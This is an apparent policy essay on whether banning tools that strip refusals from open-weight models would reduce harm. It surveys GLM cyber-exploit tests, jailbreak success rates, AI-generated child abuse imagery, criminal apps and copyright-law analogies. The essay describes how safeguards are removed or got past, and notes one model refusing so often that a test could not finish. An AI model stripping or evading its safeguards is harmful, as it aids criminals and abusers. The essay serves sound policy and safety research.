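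In July, open-weight models still appeared to be far behind the best closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, the two models scored 4 and 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

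A researcher at Anthropic also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was an expert who knew what to ask for, but spent less than an hour supervising the model. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, which gives it a reason to stress the risks of open ones. However, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's ability and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

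Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at the lower figure, an attacker who tried twice would succeed about 87 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. Stripping the model cost about 1,200 dollars, according to Vonk. A criminal group could easily afford that, but it would mainly gain convenience, since cheaper methods already got past the safeguards most of the time.

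### Models that refuse little to begin with

GLM-5.2 is a harder case for a restriction on removal tools because the model refused little in testing even with its safety training intact. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, the released model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

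CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests on a downloaded copy that nobody had stripped. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had a plainly criminal purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks made little difference. It never refused the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component, which stated no criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, but less often than other Chinese ones.

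The two sets of results are consistent if the model was responding mainly to stated intent. It would refuse a user who announced a crime but help one who presented the same work as a technical exercise. Defenders also build attacks to prove that a flaw is real, so a developer can't train a model to refuse all such work without losing legitimate users. Z.ai may have deliberately chosen to allow some of it. Either way, removing the refusals from GLM-5.2 would have changed its answers to users who announced a crime without changing the help it already gave with exploits.

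A rule against removal tools can only prevent harm that the original model's refusals would have prevented. GLM-5.2's refusals would not have prevented the exploit work that most worries security officials, and GLM-5.3's probably would not have prevented a good deal of it. The rule would do more for models trained to refuse reliably, but it doesn't govern how developers train them. A legislator worried about cyberattacks would therefore have to consider what developers release as well as how others modify those models.

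## Recorded misuse and how much of it depends on stripped models

The second premise is that a larger supply of stripped models causes more harm. Police, charities and researchers have recorded many harmful uses of AI, but most of their records show only that an offender used some kind of AI. Evidence for the premise has to show that the offender used a stripped model and would have done less harm without it.

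Forum posts are the weakest evidence, because people on criminal forums boast, advertise and repeat rumours. Software built for crime shows that someone put some effort into it, but not that anyone used it or lost money to it. Court cases and incident records concern real offences, and a seized computer may reveal which model the offender used. But they leave out everyone the police never caught, and they rarely establish what the offender would have done with a different tool.

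Controlled studies can answer that last question because researchers decide who gets which tool and compare the results, although their volunteers are not criminals. A change in crime rates after a tool appears would be the most direct evidence of harm to society, but also the hardest to interpret, because new models come out every month and any of them could be the cause.

### Sexual images of children

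The evidence of harm is strongest for AI-generated sexual images of children. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it, reached the same view. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They found 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before, and placed 65 percent of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 percent of criminal videos made without AI.

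*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly average nearly tripled.

These figures do not measure how much material exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that the video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. American figures are even harder to interpret. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite more than 440,000 reports of AI-related child exploitation to the US national clearinghouse in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 for 2023–2024. This rise of more than sixtyfold probably reflects changes in how companies detect and report material as well as more offending. Still, the IWF's analysts have examined thousands of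 images and videos, and few dispute that the problem is large and growing.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material harms real children. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some of which offenders had trained to imitate known abuse victims. Other offenders use fabricated pictures for blackmail. In a survey that Kale and colleagues cite, 13 percent of American sexual extortion victims said the perpetrator had used AI to create the blackmail material.

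This is good evidence that modified open-weight models cause harm, but offenders mostly modify them by retraining an image model on pictures of abuse, not by removing a text model's refusals. This retraining, which often produces a small add-on file for the model, teaches it to depict a particular child or act. Abliteration doesn't teach a model anything new, and Heretic works on language models. A rule against removal tools would therefore not affect the main method of producing these images, whereas Britain's new offence of adapting a model to create such material directly targets it.

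Some image models need no retraining. Kale and colleagues trained models on separate sets of photographs, one of people with blonde hair and one of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate pictures of blonde people in glasses, although no training picture had combined the two. They used these harmless features as stand-ins because generating the illegal images is a crime even for a safety test. They worry that a model which has learned about children from ordinary photographs and about sex from adult pornography can combine the two.

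Tools that produce fake nudes are also available ready-made. The research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven made such pictures without the testers having to bypass any safeguard, according to a summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*.

The timing also makes removal tools a less likely cause of the misuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), citing the European police agency Europol, dates the major change in misuse to the release of open image models in 2021 and 2022. Arditi's paper on the refusal direction appeared in 2024 and Heretic in late 2025. The jump in videos came in a year when open video models became much more widely available, and Heretic existed for only the last part of that year.

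Stripped text models could still contribute in smaller ways, such as by giving technical help. Internet Watch Foundation analysts found offenders discussing how they got ordinary closed chatbots to help them install and adjust image tools by hiding what the images would show. A stripped model would make that deception unnecessary, but offenders can evidently get the help without one.

Sexual role-play is a more direct use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined an erotic chat service with more than 14,000 active users, some of whom had written scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The service ran on renamed copies of openly available uncensored models. Refusals matter a great deal here because a well-trained model would decline to play the child.

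It is uncertain how far such conversations lead to the abuse of real children. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a Finnish survey in which 37 percent of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. The survey covered abuse material in general, not AI role-play, and people who already wanted such contact may have been more likely to seek out the material.

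### Applications built for crime

The largest count for cybercrime comes from 10a Labs' study of GitHub applications that rely on stripped models. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. As with the firm's count of models, an AI classifier made these judgements and nobody checked a sample.

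Two security professionals did check a smaller collection, Lin and colleagues' set of 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models. The reviewers agreed closely and judged only 14 applications malicious, or 6 percent, compared with 25 percent in the larger study. All 14 offered erotic role-play or storytelling, and none offered hacking. At 6 percent, 10a Labs' collection would contain about 100 malicious applications instead of 411.

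The two teams searched at different times and used different criteria, so the real share could have risen between the studies. An AI classifier may also have mistaken security tools for criminal ones, since a program that probes a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether a thief or a hired tester runs it. The 10a Labs applications included 257 cybersecurity tools but only nine dedicated malware generators.

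Most of these programs seem to have attracted little interest. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or about seven each. Exceptions included one developer's hacking chatbot, with 201 stars, and the same developer's malware generator, with 25. Both ran on a model older than Heretic. According to 10a Labs, the developer made them malicious through added instructions, connected tools and design, without further changing the model. Stars also don't measure harm to victims, since a single competent gang could do great damage with a program that nobody else has bookmarked.

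Lin and colleagues also identified 52 browser-based services that ran on uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering both. The researchers count erotic role-play as a malicious service. That classification is defensible when the role-play involves children but too broad when adults are writing fiction for themselves. The evidence of cybercrime in the ordinary sense comes mainly from the ten hacking and malicious-code services, and the researchers did not trace any of them to a completed attack.

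The paper's term "uncensored" covers both stripped models and models that never had any safety training, including one with over 19 million downloads. A law against removal tools would not apply to the second group.

### What criminals talk about

Underground forums provide some evidence of what criminals choose. Lin and colleagues narrowed 16,106 listings from three such forums to 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. The other 12 shared advice, including a script for building a private chatbot that would write malicious code without refusing. Those 12 posts are troubling despite their small number, because many readers can use one clear set of instructions.

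Interest in chatbots made for criminals seems to have faded before removing safety training became automatic. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in cybercrime communities, found that discussion of "Dark AI", the forums' name for models sold without safeguards, had declined since early 2024 and largely given way to talk of jailbreaking mainstream models. Forum members had posted excitedly about Dark AI's willingness to discuss crime, but the conversations they shared were mostly very general. One member pointed out that a chatbot on sale to criminals was just GPT-J, a free model from 2021 that anyone could run.

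The study describes offline models as slower and far lower in quality than mainstream ones, and as demanding on hardware. If that were still true, a criminal would usually do better to trick a good closed model than to strip a mediocre open one. But the description is quickly going out of date. After GLM-5.3's results in Anthropic's tests, a criminal who dismissed open models in 2024 would have good reason to reconsider them. The paper appeared in March 2026, only a few months after Heretic, so it could reflect little of the tool's effect.

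Threat reports by AI developers are biased in the opposite direction from studies of GitHub. A company can examine the accounts of people who misuse its own service, but it has no record of what someone does with a downloaded model. Its reports will therefore mostly describe misuse of closed models, whichever kind criminals prefer, and a reader who relied on them alone would underestimate misuse of stripped models.

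Police records of misuse can also identify the tool, but some do so more precisely than others. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites a survey in which 56 percent of law enforcement professionals had encountered "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, in cases involving minors. This figure provides little information about the underlying models. Police were more specific in the case of Hugh Nelson, who was convicted in Britain in 2024. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, Nelson used a 3D graphics program with an AI function to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, and sold some of them. Police named the program, which was not a stripped language model.

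### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the pilot test of 27 models, also keeps a record of incidents. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases in which AI had served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

Tech Against Terrorism did not separate stripped models from intact ones in those totals, so the number of cases involving a stripped model could be zero or several. AI also did not necessarily cause the 70 deaths, since some of the attackers might have killed just as many people with the help of a search engine, or with no help.

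Recorded cases probably also overrepresent hosted chatbots, because their use is easier to discover. A company may hold a record of the plotter's questions, while investigators can find evidence of a model on a private laptop only if they get hold of the machine and know what to look for. Suppose that equal numbers of plotters used chatbots and private stripped models, and that investigators discovered the AI use of half the chatbot users but only a tenth of the others. A tracker with 30 cases would then contain 25 chatbot users and five people with stripped models. The proportions are invented, but any such gap in detection would make a tracker full of ordinary chatbots weaker evidence against the premise than it looks. Arrests also lag behind the conduct by months or years, so most of the effect of a tool released in late 2025 would not yet be visible.

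The best-known claim about a stripped model and terrorism comes from a message in a pro-ISIS chat room, found by the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists. NPR reports that the poster claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. NPR does not identify the model or say whether its answer was correct, and the poster may have made up the claim. At most, the message shows that a sympathiser with a terrorist group knew such models existed and thought them worth mentioning. NPR calls the evidence of how people use altered models anecdotal.

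Terrorists could plausibly adopt stripped models, because they have tended to prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. A stripped model on a private computer fits that description well, and no company can watch the user or close an account. The same preference has led some scholars to doubt that AI will change terrorism very much. The plausibility of adoption doesn't show that it has happened, or that a plotter with such a model gets further than one without it.

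### What offenders would use instead

If stripped models disappeared, an offender could still trick a closed model, jailbreak an intact open one, choose a model that never had refusals, or go back to a search engine. The recorded cases include most of these. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence and to make sexual deepfakes of children. The forum study found criminals jailbreaking mainstream models. Of the 52 browser services that Lin and colleagues studied, 71 percent also offered a closed model or one with its safety training intact, which suggests that their customers do not always want an uncensored one.

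This evidence doesn't show what share of offenders would switch successfully. Someone who already uses a closed model has shown that it is good enough for their purpose. Someone who chose a stripped model may have done so because closed ones refused, or merely because the stripped one was convenient. The records don't separate these two groups, and the first is the one that matters for marginal risk.

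Privacy is the best reason to think that some offenders would not switch to closed models. On the dark-web forums that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) monitors, offenders advise one another against cloud services because the provider could identify them, and some forums ban members who use these services to make abuse images. But in January 2026 a forum member shared 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. Three met the legal threshold for abuse material, though the IWF could not verify where they came from.

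However, privacy comes from running a model on one's own computer, so an intact open-weight model is just as private as a stripped one. Its refusals are also often easy to get past. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes forum members sharing established jailbreaks for open models, which they call "frozen in time". Since the developer can't patch a downloaded copy, a prompt that works on it once will keep working. An offender can therefore get answers in secret without a removal tool.

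The tool adds reliability and ease. These probably matter little to an organised gang, which has the resources to test prompts, unless it is automating its crimes. A scam program that sends a model thousands of requests an hour can't stop to reword each one the model refuses.

Search engines can supply facts, but they can't write a thousand personalized phishing messages or keep up a conversation with a victim. So the premise is more plausible for fraud and abusive role-play, where the offender uses the model's output directly to commit the crime, than for looking up information.

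### Whether people achieve more with a stripped model

Neither counts of misuse nor tests on models alone can establish how much a tool helps. A model may give a correct answer that a novice cannot carry out, or a flawed one that an expert would correct. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot partly addressed this problem. For each request, it used automated web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. Nine of the 27 models gave technically accurate and usable instructions on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and at least seven of those nine still had their safety training. The pilot involved no human volunteers, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions.

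Experiments with volunteers would give better evidence, but what they can show depends on which groups they compare. Comparing novices who use a chatbot with novices who use only a search engine would measure what AI adds, which is useful to know, but not what removing refusals adds. If the chatbot group did better with an intact model, that would be a reason to worry about all capable models. If it did no better, the refusals might have held it back, or the model might not have known enough. Only adding a group with a stripped copy of the same model could show which.

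The experiment on security tasks cited in Young's paper has the closest design. It correctly compared stripped and intact versions, but it scored the models rather than people.

### A study that would isolate the tool's effect

10a Labs, Lin and colleagues, and the IWF all recorded misuse without a comparison group, so their work does not isolate the effect of a removal tool on harm, nor did they set out to do so. Two kinds of study could isolate that effect, and each would offset some of the other's weaknesses.

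One is a randomised experiment. Researchers would give novices the same task and the same time, and assign each person by lot to one of four groups:

- a search engine only
- an intact open-weight model and a search engine
- the same intact model and search engine, with a list of known jailbreaks
- a stripped copy of that model and a search engine

Judges who did not know which group each person was in would then score what that person produced. The tool's effect is the success rate with the stripped model minus the highest rate among the other three groups, because a sensible offender without the stripped model would turn to the best alternative. Comparing the stripped model only with the intact one would exaggerate this effect if jailbreaks worked nearly as well.

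The task has to be safe but look dangerous enough that the intact model often refuses it. For example, participants could break into a computer that the researchers own or write scam messages to people who have agreed to receive them. If the intact model readily helped with the task, as GLM-5.2 did with browser attacks, the stripped and intact groups would get the same help and the experiment would show no difference between them. Some crimes can't be tested directly this way. As Kale and colleagues explain, in the United States even safety researchers may not generate sexual images of children, so an experiment on that crime would have to use harmless stand-ins.

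The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 20 to 40 percent by the usual statistical standards, and about 290 in each to detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent. A small study that found no difference could easily have missed an important one.

Even a good experiment would show only what people can do when someone hands them a tool. It would not show how many criminals pick it up. For that, researchers need records of real offences before and after a tool appears, together with a comparison that absorbs everything else that changed in the meantime. They could compare offences for which intact models usually refuse to help (*A*) with similar offences for which they usually help anyway (*B*). If 0 marks the year before the tool and 1 the year after, the estimated effect is:

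(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

Suppose cases of type A rose from 100 to 150 after Heretic's release, while cases of type B rose from 100 to 130. Better models and more users would have raised both, so the estimate is that Heretic added 20 cases, not 50. This method assumes that the two types would have grown equally without the tool. Researchers could check whether they had moved together in earlier years. They would also have to watch for offenders switching from one type of crime to the other.

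The calculation is easy, but few of the necessary records exist. Police would have to note which model they found on a seized computer and whether its safety training had been removed. To establish that, they would have to compare the model's weights with the developer's original, since anyone can put "uncensored" in a file's name.

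## Copyright law's ban on tools that break digital locks

The third premise, that a rule would reduce the supply or use of stripped models, depends partly on whether any law can make a program scarce once people have copied it. American copyright law provides more than 25 years of evidence on this. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, bans breaking the digital locks on films, music and software, and supplying the tools to do it.

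### Two bans and their exemptions

The statute, as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Someone who decrypts a DVD without the studio's permission breaks this rule even if they never copy the film.

A separate ban applies to suppliers. Nobody may make, import, offer to the public or otherwise traffic in a technology, product or service that meets any one of these conditions:

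- its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent an access control
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention
- its supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention, directly or through someone else

Meeting any one condition makes a tool illegal to supply, so adding a minor innocent use to a lock-breaking program doesn't protect the supplier. Even a program with many innocent uses is illegal to supply if the supplier advertises it for breaking locks. None of the conditions depends on what a particular customer does with the tool.

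Congress set a different rule for copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work they can already open, such as duplicating it. Supplying tools that break these controls is illegal under the same three conditions, but breaking the controls is not. According to vLex's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, Congress left that legal to preserve fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism and teaching.

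Congress lets the Librarian of Congress exempt certain users from the ban on breaking access controls. The Librarian considers exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) explains that petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The 2024 exemptions allow university teachers and students, among others, to decrypt DVDs to use short clips.

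These exemptions cover the act of breaking a lock but not the tools, because under the statute nobody can use an exemption as a defence against any other provision, including the tool ban. A film lecturer may therefore lawfully decrypt a disc, while the person who gave her the software has broken the law. On a literal reading, she might break it herself by writing the program, since the ban covers making a tool as well as distributing one. This gap probably exists because officials can limit an exemption to lecturers, but a program written for them would work for anyone.

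A few narrow, permanent exceptions do cover tools. Encryption researchers may build a tool and share it with collaborators, but only if they obtained the work lawfully and tried to get permission first. A court must also consider whether the researcher works or has trained in the field, and whether they published the results in a way that helps infringers. Security testers need authorization from the owner or operator of the computer. An amateur who posts code publicly gets little protection from either exception.

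### DeCSS and youtube-dl

In September 1999 a 15-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two other people took apart a licensed DVD player and found the method and keys that unlocked its discs, according to The IT Law Wiki. Hollywood studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting the code of the resulting decryption program, DeCSS, on the magazine's website. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit sided with the studios and rejected Corley's free-speech defence. The ruling barred Corley even from linking to the code, Hilden (2001) notes in *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting or Even Linking*.

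The studios won the case, but people can still decrypt DVDs. In the 2024 exemption round, the Organization for Transformative Works reported that makers of fan videos prefer footage ripped from discs because its quality is high enough to edit. Other petitioners described professors showing DVD clips in class. The Librarian renewed the exemptions for both groups, and one of the exemptions also covers schoolchildren working under a teacher's supervision. Few of these people can have written their own decryption software, so they must be getting it from people who are legally forbidden to supply it.

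This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how many people would have ripped discs without the ban. The ban may have done more to keep copying features out of mainstream products, because established companies are easy to find and have money to lose.

In autumn 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a free program that downloads online videos. The association called it a circumvention device, and GitHub took it down. Developers then posted more copies on GitHub and on a rival site, GitLab, according to The Next Web (2020). GitHub restored the original after about three weeks.

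GitHub restored youtube-dl after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2020), which represented the developers, sent a letter arguing that the program circumvents no protection measure on YouTube. Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl* reports that the program also does not decrypt the commercial locks that subscription services such as Netflix use. No court decided who was right, and a demand letter had been enough to remove a program that people used to transcribe interviews and archive videos, including evidence of human rights abuses.

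GitHub called section 1201 "outdated and too broad" for source code but said the company had to comply, according to WITNESS's *Archivists’ Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim*. It promised a million dollars for a fund to defend developers, and it now has lawyers and technical experts review each section 1201 claim by hand. The episode suggests that a tool ban can work fastest when a cautious hosting company removes a tool, whether or not the tool is illegal. It also suggests that a ban can do little to reduce supply, although nobody reported how many people used the copies.

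### Whether infringement fell

Copyright owners wanted to make these tools scarcer to reduce infringement. Four economic studies are relevant to that aim, but none isolates the effect of the tool ban. Two measure the effects of shutting down a service, one of blocking websites, and one of removing the locks themselves.

Megaupload was a file-hosting site that carried about 4 percent of the world's internet traffic. American authorities closed it in January 2012 on charges of aiding copyright infringement. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compares 12 countries where Megaupload's popularity had varied widely. In the month before the closure, nearly 17 percent of internet users in Spain had visited it or its sister site, compared with just under 2 percent in the United States. Digital film sales and rentals rose most where Megaupload had been most popular, as would be expected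 if the closure pushed people towards legal films. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised the major studios' digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over 18 weeks.

Megaupload's closure affected cinema revenue differently. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, compared films that had been available on the site with films that had not, in 14 countries. On average, the closure reduced the revenue of the films that had been available, and only those showing in a large number of cinemas gained. They suggest that people who watch pirated copies recommend films to people who pay, and that smaller films depend on these recommendations because they lack the advertising budgets of blockbusters. Both results can be true, since Danaher and Smith studied only home viewing and major studios.

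Website blocking provides better evidence on displacement. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain by comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. In 2012, internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, the most popular piracy site. Its users moved to other piracy sites or got round the block, and use of legal services did not rise. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, piracy fell and affected users' visits to paid streaming sites rose by 7 to 12 percent.

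Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing dozens has to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk malware. The pirated films remained online throughout, so the blocks worked by adding inconvenience. The study also cites earlier work on Kino.to, a German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere. New linking sites replaced it after the authorities shut it down.

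These results probably overstate what a tool ban can do. A piracy site supplies new films every week, so closing or blocking it interrupts a service its users keep needing. But a lock-breaking program that someone has already downloaded keeps working after its distributor disappears, at least until the lock changes. The British results still suggest that removing a tool from one site achieves little if people know where else to find it, and that restricting many sources at once could deter casual users.

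Protecting digital locks may not have helped sellers. The record company EMI removed copying restrictions from its digital music in 2007, while the other three major companies did not finish doing so until 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) used this gap to compare EMI's sales with those of the other companies, across 5,864 albums by 634 artists. Removing the restrictions raised digital sales by 10 percent overall and by 30 percent for lower-selling albums, but did not raise sales of the top sellers.

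Zhang argues that sharing helped listeners discover less famous music. Some artists had released albums with both EMI and another company, and after EMI dropped its locks, their lower-selling albums at the other company sold better too. Those albums had not changed, so greater convenience can't explain the increase. EMI chose to drop its locks, so the finding does not show what would have happened if lock-breaking tools had been legal. But if some locks reduced their owners' sales, a law protecting those locks may have had little benefit to weigh against its drawbacks.

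### The effect on researchers

Two cases from 2001 shaped the debate about those drawbacks. Edward Felten, a university professor, had defeated software that protected digital music and faced a threat of liability if he presented his findings. The FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, while he was in the United States for a hacking conference, and prosecutors charged him under the tool ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* reported that neither case had led to a definitive court interpretation of the act. A jury acquitted Sklyarov's employer, ElcomSoft, in December 2002, but jury verdicts do not set legal precedent.

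Felten's case is better evidence of harm to research than Sklyarov's, because Felten was threatened over an academic presentation. Sklyarov's company sold its program, so the charges were close to the kind Congress had in mind, but his arrest could still reasonably have frightened researchers.

Later evidence comes mostly from official proceedings. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress created an exemption for good-faith security research on certain devices, such as cars and medical equipment, and in 2018 removed the limits on device type. The 2024 rule renewed the exemption. Since petitioners must prove that the ban hinders lawful work, these decisions show that officials found at least some of the researchers' complaints convincing. But the exemption does not allow anyone to distribute the tools that the research may need.

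The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on the exemptions, wrote in a letter to the Copyright Office that the records of nine exemption rounds contain many examples of companies misusing access controls, including software vendors resisting research that could expose flaws (NTIA, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes manufacturers of durable goods suing under section 1201 for reasons that critics consider anti-competitive.

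The evidence of a chilling effect comes from individual cases and testimony, which establish that section 1201 has obstructed some lawful work, but not how much. Neither the petitioners nor the agencies counted the projects that researchers abandoned because of the law. The estimates of lost and recovered film revenue are more precise, which could lead a legislator to give them more weight than they deserve.

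### The 2024 request for AI research

In the same 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters widened the request to cover research on "trustworthiness", which also included harmful outputs. These supporters included a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that promotes legal protection for security research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

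The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) nevertheless recommended against an exemption because section 1201 was not what was hindering the researchers. Nearly all the evidence concerned models that companies run on their own servers. A company can close a researcher's account on such a model, and an exemption would not require the company to reopen it.

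The Register also concluded that the researchers were probably not circumventing anything. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still enters a valid password, and most courts that have considered the point do not count that as circumvention. A jailbreak is a prompt that the system processes like any other. A Copyright Office official told IPWatchdog that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

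The two sides disagreed about what proves a chilling effect. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the large number of people who had signed a letter about the lack of legal protection. The Register wanted specific examples of work that section 1201 had stopped, and the examples on record suggested other causes. One team had limited its tests of a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. The image service Midjourney had banned another researcher, who opened two more accounts and finished the project.

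NTIA gave more weight to academics' statements that they feared liability. This was reasonable, since a researcher who misunderstands the law may be just as afraid as one who understands it. But a clear statement of the law would address fear based on a misunderstanding better than an exemption would. The Register warned that an exemption could make matters worse by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law. The reasoning reassured some supporters. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the confirmation that common research methods do not violate section 1201.

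The Librarian followed the Register's advice and called section 1201 "ill-suited" to settling fundamental policy questions about new technology.

### Whether section 1201 could cover the removal of refusals

The statute's definition of "circumvent" includes removing, deactivating or impairing a technological measure without the copyright owner's authority. Abliteration removes refusals, so it fits this definition well, but a developer whose licence lets users modify the weights may already have given that authority. The greater difficulty is whether a trained refusal is the kind of measure the statute protects.

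Such a measure must control access to a copyrighted work. It is unclear whether a model's weights qualify as one, and the U.S. Copyright Office noted in 2024 that nobody had conclusively determined the copyright status of generative models. Even if weights do qualify, anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has all of them. The model's refusals affect what it writes but don't block access to the file. Groups that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs argued similarly, in opposing the 2024 request, that getting past a safety guardrail gives a user no more access to the underlying work than before.

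The measure must also, in its ordinary operation, require information, a process or a treatment that the owner has authorized before it grants access. A password meets this definition, and so does the key in a licensed DVD player. Safety training has no such key, because it only makes some replies less likely, and many reworded requests get past it. For these reasons the Register found that safety training does not effectively control access to a work.

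The Register also concluded that a section 1201 claim against retraining would face several obstacles, partly because retraining can weaken refusals by accident. A model's refusals are hard to describe as an effective lock if people can break them unintentionally while adapting the model to a task such as legal drafting.

These conclusions are persuasive but not final. The Register analysed models on company servers, had little evidence about open-weight ones and did not consider abliteration. Her recommendation does not bind courts.

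NTIA disagreed with the Register on one point, which suggests the best argument for the other side. Companies often give a chatbot hidden written instructions and train it not to reveal them. NTIA considered a jailbreak that extracts those instructions to be circumvention, because the refusal protects a specific text that already exists. This reasoning does not easily extend to a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, because that refusal does not protect an existing text. It also does not fit most downloaded models, because their users can write the hidden instructions themselves.

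A refusal to reproduce song lyrics is a harder case, because the lyrics are copyrighted and the model may have memorized them. A music publisher could argue that the refusal is a copy control, which the statute defines more broadly than an access control, as a measure that prevents or limits the exercise of a copyright owner's rights. The 2024 decision leaves this argument open because the three-yearly process covers only access controls. The maker of a general removal tool could answer that lyrics are incidental to its design, and the publisher would have to show that the tool met at least one of the three conditions. A successful claim would protect songs, and would affect refusals about weapons or malware only because the same tool removes them.

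Developers could try to gain the law's protection by building a real lock, for example by encrypting part of a model or training it to answer dangerous questions only after the user enters a password. Section 1201 would then be more likely to apply, if the model itself is a copyrighted work. A later exemption for safety researchers would allow them to break that lock but would not allow anyone to give them a tool to do it.

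## Export controls on encryption and whether code is protected speech

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States let its residents use any encryption within the country, but required the government's permission to send strong encryption abroad. These export controls were narrower than the copyright ban, which also applies within the country. They are still a useful test of whether a government can slow the spread of software, and American judges still start with the lawsuits over them when considering whether computer code is speech.

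### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the State Department classified most encryption software as a munition, under the same regulations as missiles and tanks. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and officials argued that encryption made it harder for police to uncover crimes and terrorist attacks in time to prevent them.

In practice, a company could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

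- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 128 bits: 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys

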